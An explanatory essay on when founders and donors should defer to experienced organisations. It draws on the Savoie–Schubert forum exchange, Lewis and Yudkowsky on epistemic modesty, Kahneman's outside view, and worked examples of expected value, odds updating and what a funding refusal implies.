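# When to defer to established organisations and when to back an unconventional project they reject

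## The disagreement and the ideas it rests on

Founders, inventors and donors sometimes want to pursue a project that experienced organisations in the field advise against. How far they should listen is partly a question in social epistemology, which studies how people should take others' beliefs into account when forming their own, and partly one in decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty. The usual reason for listening is that an established organisation has seen many more projects than any one founder, and most unusual projects fail. The usual reason for going ahead is that a few rejected ideas do enough good to make up for many failures.

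Two people debated versions of these positions in June 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Effective altruism is a research field and a movement that aims, according to *Effective altruism in depth*, to find the best ways to do good and put them into practice. GiveWell, one of its best-known organisations, looks for the health and development programmes that do the most good per dollar and directs donors' money to them. It directed $427 million in 2025.

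### Savoie and Schubert

The exchange began on 7 June, when Joey Savoie (2022) argued in *Deference Culture in EA* that people should defer less as they gain experience. Savoie co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start new charities. In his car-repair analogy, someone who has never looked under the bonnet should trust the mechanic, but a hobbyist with thousands of hours of practice may know more than the mechanic about a rare engine part.

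Savoie gave two examples of donors. John has read one book on effective altruism, has a settled career and doesn't plan to go deeper, so he gives 10% to charities that GiveWell recommends. Savoie thought this was the ideal choice for him. Sally has spent several hundred hours on the movement's ideas, works for one of its organisations and knows of opportunities that most people have missed. She spends several dozen hours looking into a couple of them. Savoie called it a real loss that she then splits her donation evenly between the movement's pooled funds because she assumes the full-time grantmakers must know better.

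Savoie advised people to be selective about when they defer. He suggested that a newcomer might defer on which specific charities are best but still check whether GiveWell is the best evaluator by reading its work and its critics, since asking a local organiser would be another deferral. Even someone with years of full-time experience might reasonably defer on a comparison between two malaria charities. He gave much the same advice three years later in *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie* (2025). He wrote that donors who enjoy getting into the details should look at early-stage charities, while those short of time will struggle to beat the established evaluators' recommendations.

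The researcher Stefan Schubert disagreed in the comments under Savoie's post, writing that many effective altruists defer too little. He argued that when people weigh up the effects of an action, they should as a first approximation give their own beliefs the same weight as other people's, and that most people give their own far too much. He thought the movement had shifted away from this tendency, though probably not far enough. He had also noticed people on the forum criticising long-standing practices without asking whether those who had thought about them for longer had seen something the critics had missed. When another commenter asked for specific examples, Schubert offered some general patterns but said he couldn't demonstrate that any of them involved too little deference, because readers would judge each case by their own views of what works.

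Savoie replied on 9 June with counterexamples. Experienced organisations and people, he wrote, had recommended against both Charity Entrepreneurship and FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. He considered both extremely valuable compared with, say, a local chapter leader who follows standard practice. He added that people often forget that work outside the Overton window has an "extremely high upside value", though it fails more often. FTX filed for bankruptcy five months later (Morris, 2022, *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO*).

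Two examples would have been weak evidence in any case. Savoie chose them because they seemed to have gone well, and nobody in the thread tried to count the projects that failed after experienced people had advised against them. Without that count, we can't tell whether the advice was bad on the whole or wrong only in these two cases.

The two men also disagreed less than they seemed to. Savoie agreed that people should give their own view the same weight as the views of "epistemic peers", people equally well placed to judge. But he objected that a donor who follows a large organisation also adopts its ethical assumptions, such as how much animals matter or how to weigh health against income, often without noticing. Extra hours of research do little to settle such questions. He also doubted that hours of thought are a good measure of whom to trust. A research institute may hire people who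 already share its outlook, and outsiders often greatly overestimate how carefully anyone has examined a question.

### Deference and the outside view

Deference means adopting another's judgment instead of keeping or forming one's own. It comes in degrees, so a founder who expected a 20% chance of success and drops to 12% after hearing from a sceptical funder has deferred in part. Asking for advice, thinking it over and rejecting it is not deference. Employees go along with their managers' decisions, whatever they privately think, so that a team can work together, but a founder owes no such obedience to a funder who has said no. Deference doesn't always favour caution, since a newcomer who starts an unusual project on the word of experienced people is also deferring.

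People often confuse deference with the outside view, and the story behind the term "outside view" is a good reason to keep the two apart. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Daniel Kahneman recalled a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long the draft textbook would take. The answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average.

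The first set of estimates came from the inside view, which means judging a case by its own details and a model of how the work will go. Fox's later answers came from the outside view, which means judging a case by how similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out. Kahneman recommends starting from the success rate in the reference class and then adjusting for what is known about the particular case, as Fox did when he placed the team a little below the average.

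The book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it. Kahneman said that such an accurate forecast was a fluke and shouldn't count as evidence for the method. His argument for the outside view is a general one, and it depends on choosing the reference class properly, which is hard for an unusual project. "New charities", "new charities with experienced founders" and "ideas that one funder turned down" may have quite different success rates, and a founder and a funder can each easily pick the class that suits them.

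Fox was the established expert, but his own first estimate had fallen within the same optimistic range as everyone else's. If the team had simply deferred to him, it would have got the wrong answer. His knowledge of comparable past projects helped, but he didn't consult it until somebody asked. Trusting an organisation because it has seen more projects therefore assumes two things, that it has a record of comparable cases and that it used the record when it gave its advice. A founder can often check the second assumption by asking which past projects the organisation had in mind.

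### The Overton window

Savoie's phrase about the Overton window comes from politics. In the mid-1990s Joseph Overton was an executive at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. He needed to show potential donors how an organisation that takes no part in elections could still influence policy. His former colleague Joe Lehman recalled, in the Mackinac Center's *Larry Reed and Joe Lehman on the Overton Window and Joe Overton*, that Overton made a cardboard mock-up of a brochure with a sliding window, but that the brochure was too expensive to produce. Overton called the idea the window of political possibilities. He died in 2003, and his colleagues renamed it after him.

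Russell (2006) explained the Overton window with a yardstick standing on end. The whole stick is the range of possible policies on an issue, from one extreme to the other, and the window is the part that politicians can support without hurting their chances at the next election. In Michigan in the 1980s, for example, no politician could seriously propose charter schools. As voters heard more about them, the window expanded to include them. Russell said explicitly that a policy outside the window may be better than those inside it. Politicians stay inside because of what their voters will accept.

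The term has since spread beyond politics. The Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025) cites writers who have applied it to hardcore music and men's footwear. Savoie also used it loosely, without defining it. For a founder, the most useful definition of the window is the range of projects that an organisation can back without losing standing with its donors or peers, which keeps Russell's point about incentives. An unusual project can still fall inside the window. For example, a new way of reminding parents about vaccinations may be quite novel without embarrassing anyone.

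### An example in numbers

The remaining terms are easier to define with an invented example. A project costs $1 million, and its founder gives it a 20% chance of producing 4,000 units of good and an 80% chance of producing nothing. A unit could be a year of healthy life or anything else, as long as it is the same for every option. The best conventional use of the $1 million produces 200 units for certain. An experienced organisation has considered the project and declined to fund it.

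The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. On the founder's figures, the project's is

0.2 × 4,000 + 0.8 × 0 = 800 units,

which is four times the 200 units from the conventional use. The project will never actually produce 800 units. It will produce 4,000 or nothing, and 800 is the average over many such attempts.

Variance measures how widely the outcomes spread around that average. To compute it, take each outcome's distance from 800, square it, and average the squares using the same probabilities:

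0.2 × (4,000 − 800)² + 0.8 × (0 − 800)² = 2,560,000.

The standard deviation, the square root of this variance, is 1,600 units, twice the expected value. The conventional option has a variance of zero. Variance has no value in its own right, though people who like long shots sometimes talk as though it did. If the money must be given out all at once, this project's extra spread adds nothing compared with a project that has a 50% chance of 1,600 units, which has the same expected value and half the standard deviation.

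A wide spread of possible outcomes can be an advantage when the funder is able to react to early results. A funder who drops a project at the first bad results, and puts more money into it after good ones, loses only a little in the bad cases and keeps all of the gain in the good ones. Option value is the extra worth of a choice that lets one stop, continue or expand in this way after learning more. The advantage depends on somebody being willing to stop. Kahneman's team could have stopped after a year, when Fox gave them the information they needed to decide, but they talked for a few minutes and carried on as before.

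All of this depends on the figures, and Savoie is more cautious about them than his remark about upside might suggest. In Ambitious Impact's question session he wrote, "I am comfortable with risk but discount EV [expected value] models based on uncertainty." In his experience, estimates of very large effects tend to shrink towards no effect as evidence comes in. If a founder quoted him in support of a 4,000-unit project, he would probably question that estimate.

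### What to believe and what to do

Much of the disagreement about unusual projects comes from confusing whether a project will succeed with whether anyone should try it. The founder in the example gives the project a 20% chance of success, and so already accepts that it will probably fail. An organisation that replies "we think this will probably fail" has so far told the founder nothing new.

The project has a higher expected value than the conventional use whenever its chance of success is above 5%, because 5% of 4,000 is 200. If the organisation puts the chance at 10%, half the founder's figure, the expected value falls to 400 units, and on these numbers the project is still the better use of the money. At 2% it falls to 80, and the founder should give up. The founder needs to know whether the chance is above or below 5%, and "probably fail" could mean either.

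Founders tend to make the opposite mistake and treat a large payoff as a reason to think success is likely. The 4,000-unit payoff is no evidence about the 20% chance of success. If anything, a large payoff gives founders a motive to overrate their chances.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers commonly get both questions wrong, in opposite directions, because they treat each problem as unique. Their forecasts are too optimistic because they neglect the statistics of past cases. They are also too cautious about each gamble because they consider it apart from the others they will face, and so miss how risks even out over many gambles. With 100 independent projects like the one above, the average result per project would still be 800 units, but the standard deviation of that average would be only 160, a tenth of the figure for a single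 project. So a founder may need to lower the 20% estimate, while the funder needs to become more willing to pay for projects at the lower figure. Spreading risk over many projects helps the funder more, because the founder may have time for only two or three.

Schubert's rule that people should give others' estimates of an action's effects as much weight as their own is about beliefs. Savoie's point about upside is about action, and he had already granted that unconventional work fails more often. A founder could therefore follow Schubert's rule, lower the 20% estimate after the organisation's refusal, and still go ahead for Savoie's reason. How far to lower it depends on how much the organisation knows that the founder doesn't. With a break-even point of 5%, the founder can lower the estimate considerably and still have a case for going ahead.

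## How much weight to give an experienced organisation's view

In 2017 Gregory Lewis, who was then researching catastrophic biological risks, defended a strong form of epistemic modesty, which holds that when people disagree, one's own view deserves no more weight than that of anyone equally well placed to judge. On this view, a founder whose project has been assessed by ten equally good judges should treat their own opinion as one of eleven, however convincing their own reasons seem.

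### The argument from symmetry

Lewis imagined two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They look at the same tree and tell each other everything they notice. Adam is still 80% confident that it is an oak, and Beatrice only 40%. Oliver hasn't seen the tree and has to estimate the probability from these two numbers alone. He has no reason to favour either person, so he should say 60%. If Adam and Beatrice disagreed about ten thousand trees, Oliver would do better by splitting the difference than by leaning towards one of them. Adam and Beatrice know as much about their own abilities as Oliver does, so Lewis concluded that they should move to 60% as well.

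Adam's 80% already reflects his own reasons, so splitting the difference doesn't throw them away, though he may feel that it does. If he then nudges the answer up because the leaves still look like oak leaves to him, he counts that evidence twice.

The argument gets stronger with more people because, if their errors are independent, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of their number. With ten people it is about a third of one person's error, and with a hundred it is a tenth. Some judges are also better than others. Lewis compared a layperson and a specialist to a sundial and an atomic clock, since someone who can read the clock learns nothing more from the sundial. Similarly, a first-time founder's estimate of the cost of delivering vaccines may add nothing to the estimate of an organisation that has evaluated dozens of vaccination programmes.

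Founders often reply that the organisation is biased or behind the times. Lewis answered this kind of complaint by asking, "How are you better?" A funder's poor record of picking projects is no reason to trust the judgement of a founder who has no record at all. A founder who accuses funders of following fashion may be just as attached to a favourite idea. Even if the founder knows better than the funder, people who have run similar projects may know more than either of them and share the funder's doubts.

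Lewis was also suspicious of arguments that seem decisive. A student who has just taken introductory economics may think they have a decisive argument against the minimum wage. Professional economists know that argument and are still divided, so they probably know something the student doesn't.

Sometimes a founder has evidence that nobody else has seen. Lewis advised forecasting what experts would think once they saw it, allowing for people's tendency to overrate their own discoveries, and adopting that view. It is better still to show experts the evidence and see how much they change their minds. Lewis passed on Pablo Stafforini's idea for turning this into a bet, in which an enthusiast and a sceptic hire an expert to read the enthusiast's case. The sceptic pays the fee if the expert changes their mind, and otherwise the enthusiast pays. For a $1 million project, a few days of an independent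 expert's time would be a cheap test.

### Impressions and beliefs

Lewis wanted people to keep forming their own views. He distinguished a person's confidence "by my lights" from their confidence all things considered, and readers of his essay pointed out that others already called these impressions and beliefs. In the running example, the founder's 20% is an impression, and the lower figure they might adopt after hearing from a sceptical funder is a belief. The belief is the better guide to action, but Lewis thought the impression was usually more helpful to share, because beliefs that already include other people's views are hard to combine.

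Suppose Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%, and announces only the new figure. Charlie, whose own impression is 40%, averages the three numbers and gets 60%. If Beatrice had announced her original 40%, he would have got 53%. As Lewis put it, Charlie has used one and a half helpings of Adam's view. A founder who consults two organisations can make the same mistake if one formed its view by asking the other.

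An impression can itself be based on the outside view, as when a founder reviews the records of fifty similar charities and arrives at an estimate of 20%.

The distinction also lets people work on ideas they think are probably wrong. Lewis quoted the economist Scott Sumner, who develops his own theories in his research but thinks he should carry out the consensus policy if he became dictator. A founder can likewise run a project while believing it will probably fail. Lewis wondered whether most people could bear to spend years on an idea they expected to fail. He thought groundbreaking researchers might have to be overconfident. If that is true of founders too, a funder should expect the best of them to report inflated estimates.

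### What past cases add

Lewis's argument is about other people's judgment, but an experienced organisation may also have records of how earlier projects turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo advise using such records, and studies of how people plan support their advice.

In a 2002 study, Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked one group of people exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, this group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only for a finishing date, expected to be done four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Similarly, students who expected to hand in their assignments ten days early finished one day before the deadline. When the researchers asked about similar work in the past, the students said they had finished it one day before the deadline too.

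So planning in detail made the shoppers' forecasts worse, and the students already knew the right answer but hadn't used it. Both tasks were very familiar, though, whereas a new kind of charity has no past success rate to look up. Forecasting from past cases is more useful for the ordinary parts of an unusual project, such as hiring staff or getting a permit. If an organisation has watched thirty charities wait for government approval, a founder should probably accept its estimate of how long approval takes, even if the organisation has never seen a project like theirs.

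### When averaging gives the wrong answer

Meeting halfway between their estimates made sense for Adam and Beatrice because they had shared all their evidence and disagreed only about what it meant. A founder and a funder usually have different evidence, so the right estimate can be higher or lower than both of theirs.

In a June 2022 comment on Joey Savoie's post on deference, Emrik gave an example in which two equally rational people start with 1:6 odds that a claim is true, or a probability of one in seven. One sees evidence and moves to 2:1, or 67%. The other sees independent evidence and moves to 1:2, or 33%. Averaging the two probabilities gives 50%.

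Evidence multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on how strong it is. The person who went from 1:6 to 2:1 multiplied the odds by 12, and the person who went from 1:6 to 1:2 multiplied them by 3. Someone with both sets of evidence should therefore multiply by both factors:

1/6 × 12 × 3 = 6, which is odds of 6:1, or 86%.

The person at 2:1 should become more confident after hearing the other person's estimate of 33%, even though it is lower. Both started at 14%, so the evidence that moved the other person up to 33% also supports the claim.

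Simple averaging has exceptions, and Lewis gave one in a footnote, using an example from Hal Finney. Someone tosses two coins out of sight. You learn that the first landed heads and another person learns that the second did, so each of you reports a 50% chance that both are heads. Once you hear each other's reports, you can both be certain that both coins are heads, because anyone who had seen tails would have said 0%.

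Multiplying works only if the evidence is independent. Suppose both people in Emrik's example read the same report, which was worth a factor of 3, and one of them also had private evidence worth a factor of 4. Their odds would be 1:2 and 2:1, as before. But together they now have only the report and the private evidence, so the right answer is 2:1. Multiplying would count the report twice and give 6:1, while averaging would give the private evidence too little weight. Multiplying would also double-count if the second person had just heard the first one's view and toned it down, because their estimate would add no new evidence.

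For two people who start from the same odds and have independent evidence, the calculation reduces to

combined odds = (one person's odds × the other's odds) ÷ starting odds.

In the running example, suppose the organisation that declined the project estimates a 4% chance of success, while the founder estimates 20%. What the founder should believe depends on how the organisation arrived at its estimate.

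| What the organisation's 4% is based on | What the founder should believe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| The same evidence as the founder's, judged equally well | 12% | 480 units |
| Independent evidence, with both starting from a 10% success rate | 8.6% | 343 units |
| All the founder's evidence and more, judged at least as well | about 4% | 160 units |
| Independent evidence, with both starting from a 2% success rate | 34% | 1,352 units |

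The conventional use of the money produces 200 units, so the founder should give up only in the third case. In the last case the organisation's 4% counts in the project's favour, because it is twice the starting rate. The evidence in these cases is either shared or separate, but in practice it will be partly both. A founder who is told "we'd give it 4%" should ask what success rate the organisation started from and how much of the founder's evidence it had seen.

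### Yudkowsky's objections to modesty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, attacked modest epistemology in a 2017 book. He accepted that people should learn from others' success and failure, but objected that modest people judge their own reliability from a very general description of themselves and ignore more specific evidence.

One of his examples was dreaming, in which people usually think they are awake. If a third of the moments when people think they are awake occur in dreams, someone who considered only the fact that they feel awake would have to put the chance that they are at 67%. But a person who is awake has plenty of evidence that a dreamer lacks, and doesn't have to ignore it just because dreamers make the same claim. Similarly, a founder who has already built two successful charities shouldn't estimate their chances from the success rate of everyone who thinks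 their project is special.

Yudkowsky also asked an advocate of modesty why, if we should all average our opinions, the advocate didn't believe in God, as most people do. The advocate replied, "Just no." Yudkowsky took this as an admission that everyone trusts their own reasoning at some point.

These examples count against simply averaging everyone's views, but Lewis's position is more flexible. He gave more weight to people with better information or a better record, and would take the two successful charities into account. He put the probability that God exists at about 10%, well below what a headcount would suggest, partly because most believers didn't reach their view independently. But he admitted that choosing the relevant experts and correcting for their biases can require a lot of judgment about the subject itself, which is much of what Yudkowsky wanted to allow.

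Yudkowsky also described a disagreement with his colleague Anna Salamon. He wanted to teach people to ignore sunk costs, the money and effort they can't get back, by writing a careful script for local groups. She thought they should find some volunteers and improvise a session. He spent a couple of months on the script, and it failed. At the time, he wrote, an outsider comparing their records would have trusted him. Afterwards he gave Salamon's disagreement extra weight because she had heard all his reasons, still disagreed, and turned out to be right. One reader objected that neither of them was an expert on teaching and that a modest person would have asked an experienced teacher. Founders and funders can also both lack the relevant expertise. If a project depends on persuading farmers to change crops, the opinion of someone who has done that may be more useful than either side's.

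Replying to a reader of his essay, Lewis said that Yudkowsky's position requires both that experts do badly fairly often and that outsiders can tell when they do. Yudkowsky's explanations of why institutions miss good ideas mostly support the first claim. On the second, Lewis thought the record of Yudkowsky's circle was poor, with one big success on AI and little else. Carl Shulman, another researcher, credited Yudkowsky with several striking successes but thought he overestimated how often institutions go wrong. Nobody in the exchange produced a full count of Yudkowsky's bets against experts, so the disagreement rests on well-informed impressions.

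Lewis called the best contrarians he knew of "epistemic venture capitalists", because they were right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not. He concluded that they should believe the consensus until they had looked further. But that record can be good enough for a founder. Someone whose rejected ideas work one time in ten is a poor forecaster, but the founder in the running example only needs a success rate of one in twenty.

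### Disputes over the reference class

Yudkowsky agreed that the outside view beats the inside view for tasks like Christmas shopping, where the new case closely resembles the old ones, but he thought people misused it for anything less familiar. He described a founder whose product he disguised as "snowshoes". The founder didn't expect his company to grow larger than the average company in the related "flippers" industry. Yudkowsky pointed out that people would use snowshoes for quite different purposes, and asked how many of them would benefit from a better pair. The founder thought this sounded like fantasy. Yudkowsky thought the founder had let an average from the wrong industry stop him from thinking about his customers.

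Yudkowsky used the term "reference class tennis" for disputes in which each person insists on a reference class that suits them. The choice of class can matter a great deal. In the table above, the same two estimates lead to a belief of 8.6% if both sides start from a success rate of 10%, and 34% if they start from 2%. Yudkowsky later suggested treating the comparison as only an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. By this test, a charity that delivers bed nets in a new district would belong with other bed-net charities, but one that wants to replace the nets with a new kind of mosquito trap might not.

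Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complained that the term "outside view" had become too vague. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he had also heard people use it for extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a bias by guesswork, deferring to a crowd, and rejecting an idea because it sounded weird. His rough impression was that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He was writing mainly about forecasts of AI progress, and noted that people had described one well-known forecasting model as both an inside view and an outside view. He worried that people gave the other methods undeserved credit because reference classes had a good reputation, and he recommended that they drop the term and say which method they meant.

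Some readers defended the distinction. One reviewer found it very useful in practice and argued that people also misuse words like "truth" without anyone proposing to ban them. This reviewer would only have asked people to be more specific. Another reader said the two terms still mark a real difference between looking at patterns and looking at how something works. Kokotajlo called the first reviewer's milder advice very sensible but stood by his own. Yudkowsky doubted that a ban would help, because people would start calling whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting".

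If a funder says that the outside view is against a project and can list the past failures behind that judgment, the founder should take it seriously. If the funder only means that the idea seems strange, that is much weaker evidence that the project won't work, though the founder still learns how the idea strikes people, which matters for raising money.

### Modesty applied to itself

Philosophers still disagree about whether modesty is coherent. In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, Christensen (2026) defended the principle that people's confidence should reflect the evidence that their own thinking may be faulty. One of his examples is someone who does a calculation and then learns that the room is short of oxygen. People in that state make many mistakes while feeling clear-headed, so feeling sure of the answer is little reason to trust it. Founders are in a similar position if, as Kahneman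 and Lovallo argued, people who plan projects are generally too optimistic about them, because overoptimistic founders don't feel overoptimistic.

The usual objection to modesty is that it undermines itself, because many philosophers reject it and a modest person therefore shouldn't be confident in it. Lewis answered that we should be modest about everything except modesty, though he admitted this was inelegant. The philosopher Adam Elga had proposed a similar exemption. Christensen rejected it because he thought it would be immodest to claim to have found the truth about rationality where so many experts had failed.

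Instead he imagined Modini, a beginner who is 95% confident of her answer to a well-known puzzle in decision theory. She learns that just over 70% of decision theorists agree with her and more than 20% don't, so she lowers her confidence to 75%. Some advanced students then tell her that a rational person trusts their own mind and ignores evidence of their own fallibility. Modini knows they are better philosophers than she is, so she accepts that they are probably right. But she stays at 75%, so her belief now seems irrational by her own standards.

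An earlier defence of people like Modini, which Christensen had used himself, was that they care more about being accurate than about being rational. He now thinks this fails as a general defence, because a modest person may also defer to others about what accuracy is. Suppose the students persuade her that a belief's inaccuracy is its plain distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. From her position at 75%, she would calculate

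expected inaccuracy at 75% = 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375

expected inaccuracy at 95% = 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.275

and would have to conclude that her old 95% was more accurate.

His new, simpler answer is that learning about the lack of oxygen should lower someone's confidence because people short of oxygen get sums wrong. The students have told Modini that her belief fails their definition of rationality, but not that people who think as she does get more answers wrong. She therefore has no reason to change her belief, and she doesn't need a theory of accuracy to see that.

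If Christensen is right, a founder can't dismiss evidence of overconfidence by pointing out that philosophers disagree about modesty. But he left open exactly how much such evidence should lower anyone's confidence, so the founder can't use his argument to decide whether to lower a 20% estimate to 15% or 5%.

### Deciding question by question

Before asking an organisation for advice, a founder should write down their own impression, so that they can later tell it apart from other people's views. The founder should then split the decision into smaller questions, because the organisation will know more about some than others. Lewis gave an example from Eric Drexler. Astronomers and early rocket scientists agreed on the acceleration that space travel would require, but its feasibility depended on whether anyone could produce that acceleration, and the astronomers weren't experts on that. People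 who accepted the astronomers' view that space travel was infeasible had deferred to the wrong experts.

An experienced organisation's view deserves the most weight on questions of fact that it has studied. Savoie argued that someone who wants to save the most lives with high confidence can rely on GiveWell's research into malaria charities. He saw less reason to defer to GiveWell on the value judgment of how to trade higher incomes against lives saved, because GiveWell is much less confident about it.

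Value judgments can change the decision even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose success in the running example would produce 1,000 units from better health and, by the founder's values, 3,000 from higher incomes. The organisation values income a third as much, so it counts a success as 2,000 units. Both put the chance of success at 8.6%, which gives an expected value of 343 units for the founder and 171 for the organisation. The conventional use is still worth 200 units to both, because it only improves health. The founder should therefore go ahead and the organisation should decline. The founder would be wrong to lower the 8.6% because of that refusal, which came entirely from a difference in values.

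The weight given to an organisation's view should also depend on how much work it has done on the particular question. Matthew Dahlhausen, who works on climate change, commented under Savoie's post that people were extending the trust GiveWell had earned in global health to funds with far fewer researchers. He estimated that GiveWell had about five times as many staff as Animal Charity Evaluators and more than ten times as many as the climate team at Founders Pledge, which also advises donors. Staff numbers are a crude measure of quality, but they give some indication of how closely an organisation could have studied a question.

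The founder's own experience matters too. Savoie drew up a table for people in effective altruism, which he offered as a rough guide.

| Experience | Example of a question to defer on | Example of a question to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Low: has read one book and spends about an hour a week or less, for under a year | Which specific charities are best? | Is GiveWell the best charity evaluator? |
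| Medium: has read three books and spent a year or two in a local group | Which lesser-known causes are worth considering? | Which of the movement's main causes should I focus on? |
| High: has led a group for two years and worked at an organisation for one | What should a particular organisation's plan be? | How do I weigh different ethical values and kinds of evidence? |
| Very high: has worked full-time for years and thought about the movement as a whole | Which of two charities doing similar work is better? | Where are the movement's current views weakest, and what should I do differently as a result? |

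For a founder, the table's main weakness is that it measures experience of effective altruism, when experience of the project's own field may matter more. A logistics manager who has spent fifteen years moving vaccines would be in the first row, or not in the table at all, but a funder should probably defer to that manager on how to keep vaccines cold. Still, as Lewis warns, a few months of reading doesn't make someone the equal of people who have studied a question for years, so a founder with that manager's experience should be honest about which questions it covers.

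In the running example, the founder asks the organisation about its 4% estimate. Its staff started from a 10% success rate among comparable projects, which the founder accepts, but they hadn't seen the founder's evidence from the field. The founder's own impression is still 20%, but the founder should now act on a belief of 8.6%, which is above the break-even point of 5%. The founder should also send the staff that evidence. If they study it carefully and still say 4%, they have all the founder's evidence and more, and the founder should move most of the way to their figure on the facts they know best. At 4%, the project would be worth 160 units, less than the conventional use of the money.

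## What a refusal shows

In the running example the organisation gave the founder a figure of 4%, but many funders just say no. How far a refusal should lower the founder's estimate depends on how much more often the organisation refuses projects that would fail than projects that would work. If it refused every application, it would turn down all the bad projects, but founders would learn nothing from a refusal.

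### How far to lower the estimate

Suppose the founder starts at 20% and hears only that the organisation has declined. Suppose also that the organisation refuses 90% of the projects that would fail and 60% of those that would work. Of 100 projects as promising as this one, 20 would work and 80 would fail. The organisation refuses 12 of the 20 and 72 of the 80, so the chance that a refused project would work is

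12 ÷ (12 + 72) = 14.3%.

A better judge might refuse only 20% of the projects that would work, which is 4 of the 20. The chance is then

4 ÷ (4 + 72) = 5.3%.

With a 14.3% chance of success, the project's expected value is 571 units. With a 5.3% chance, it is 211, barely more than the 200 from using the money conventionally.

The same calculation is quicker in odds:

new odds = old odds × (refusal rate for projects that would work ÷ refusal rate for projects that would fail).

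The founder starts with a 20% chance of success, or odds of 1:4, and the break-even chance of 5% is odds of 1:19. A single refusal lowers the odds below break-even only if the organisation is nearly five times as likely to refuse a project that would fail as one that would work. For an organisation that refuses 90% of the projects that would fail, this means accepting at least 81% of those that would work.

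A funder with little money has to refuse many good projects, however good its judgment. Suppose 1,000 founders apply, 100 of their projects would work, and the funder can afford 20. Even if all 20 grants go to projects that would work, it still refuses 80% of the good projects along with all the bad ones. A founder who had put their project's chance of working at 20% should lower that only to 16.7% after a refusal. So founders shouldn't read too much into a refusal from a funder that turns nearly everyone away, though a grant from it would be excellent news.

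Several refusals are stronger evidence than one if each organisation judged the project separately. If organisations refuse 90% of projects that would fail and 60% of those that would succeed, a second refusal lowers the founder's chance of success to 10%, a third to 6.9% and a fourth to 4.7%, which is below break-even. But if the other three organisations declined because they had heard about the first refusal, the founder should count only one.

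The founder has to guess these rates. Asking what share of applicants the organisation funds, and whether it has ever followed up the projects it turned down, can narrow the guess. Studies of how accurately reviewers judge projects can narrow it further. A founder who has already moved to 8.6% after hearing the organisation's estimate of 4% shouldn't go lower after the refusal, since the refusal was based on that estimate.

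### Reasons for refusing

Organisations refuse projects for many reasons, and some have nothing to do with whether the project would work.

| Reason for refusing | What it suggests about the chance of success | What the founder should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Staff examined the idea and found it wanting | Possibly much lower, especially if they saw all the evidence | What is the main flaw, and which past projects had it? |
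| The project is outside the organisation's mandate | Almost nothing, because good and bad projects get the same answer | Who funds this kind of work, and what would they think of it? |
| The project lacks the proof the organisation requires | Slightly lower, because most new ideas lack it too | What result would change your mind? |
| Staff had no time to consider it | Slightly lower, if someone at least skimmed it | Who read the proposal, and for how long? |
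| The organisation has different values | Nothing, though it may think success is worth less | If the project did everything it promises, how much good would that be? |

A refusal for lack of proof is the hardest of these to interpret. An organisation that backs only programmes tested in a randomised trial will turn down every new idea at first, including the best ones. However, if a trial would have been cheap and plenty of people have had years to run one, the founder should wonder why nobody has.

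Asking why a project was refused can greatly change the founder's estimate of its chance of success. Suppose the founder initially put that chance at 20%, and thought the organisation was equally likely to reject the proposal unread as outside its mandate or to read it carefully. After a careful reading, it would refuse 90% of projects that would fail and 20% of those that would succeed. An unexplained refusal should lower the founder's estimate to 13.6%. If the founder then learns that the mandate was the reason, the estimate should return to 20%, but if staff read the proposal and rejected it, the estimate should fall to 5.3%. The founder could therefore learn from one email whether the project is worth four times as much as the conventional option or about the same.

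The stated reason may not be the real one. Staff may cite the mandate to avoid an argument, or to avoid admitting that the project would embarrass them. The founder can compare the mandate with the organisation's past grants, and can also ask staff, "If another funder paid for this, would you be pleased?" Someone who likes the idea but can't fund it will find that easy to answer.

### Who would have gained from acting on the idea

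A founder who is refused without a useful reason can still ask whether the people able to spot the idea would have gained by acting on it. Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* is largely about this question and distinguishes three properties of a system.

A market is efficient relative to a person if they can't predict which way its prices are wrong. Microsoft's share price is efficient relative to almost everyone, because thousands of well-paid professionals would profit from correcting any error.

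A system is exploitable if someone who notices an error can gain from it. House prices can be too high without being exploitable. People who know that a house is overpriced can refuse to buy it, but they can't make money by betting against it, and optimistic buyers keep the price up.

Adequacy is about results for a given cost. A health system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken every opportunity that good. An inadequate system, where such opportunities remain, can still be very hard to exploit because everyone in it is competing fiercely for something other than saving lives.

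Yudkowsky illustrated this with a model of academic research. Researchers want citations and grantmakers want prestige, so a cheap way to save lives that brings neither gets no attention. If the researchers alone had the wrong incentives, one altruistic researcher could take the idea to a willing grantmaker. When both groups have the wrong incentives, that researcher can't get funding. Founders can easily end up in the same position. A new charity may do more good per dollar than its rivals and still struggle to raise money, because every charity is competing for donations.

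In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson advises people who are competing for money, status or fame to ask why nobody has already carried out their wonderful idea. Going against the experts makes more sense where bad incentives stop institutions from adopting sensible policies, even though many of their own experts may know better.

A founder who thinks they have found a way to halve hospitals' laundry bills should be suspicious that nobody has done it, since hospitals and laundry companies would both have profited. A founder with a cheap treatment for a disease of people who can't pay has less reason to be suspicious, since no company would have made money from it. But GiveWell and similar organisations look for this kind of opportunity, so that founder should still find out whether they have considered it.

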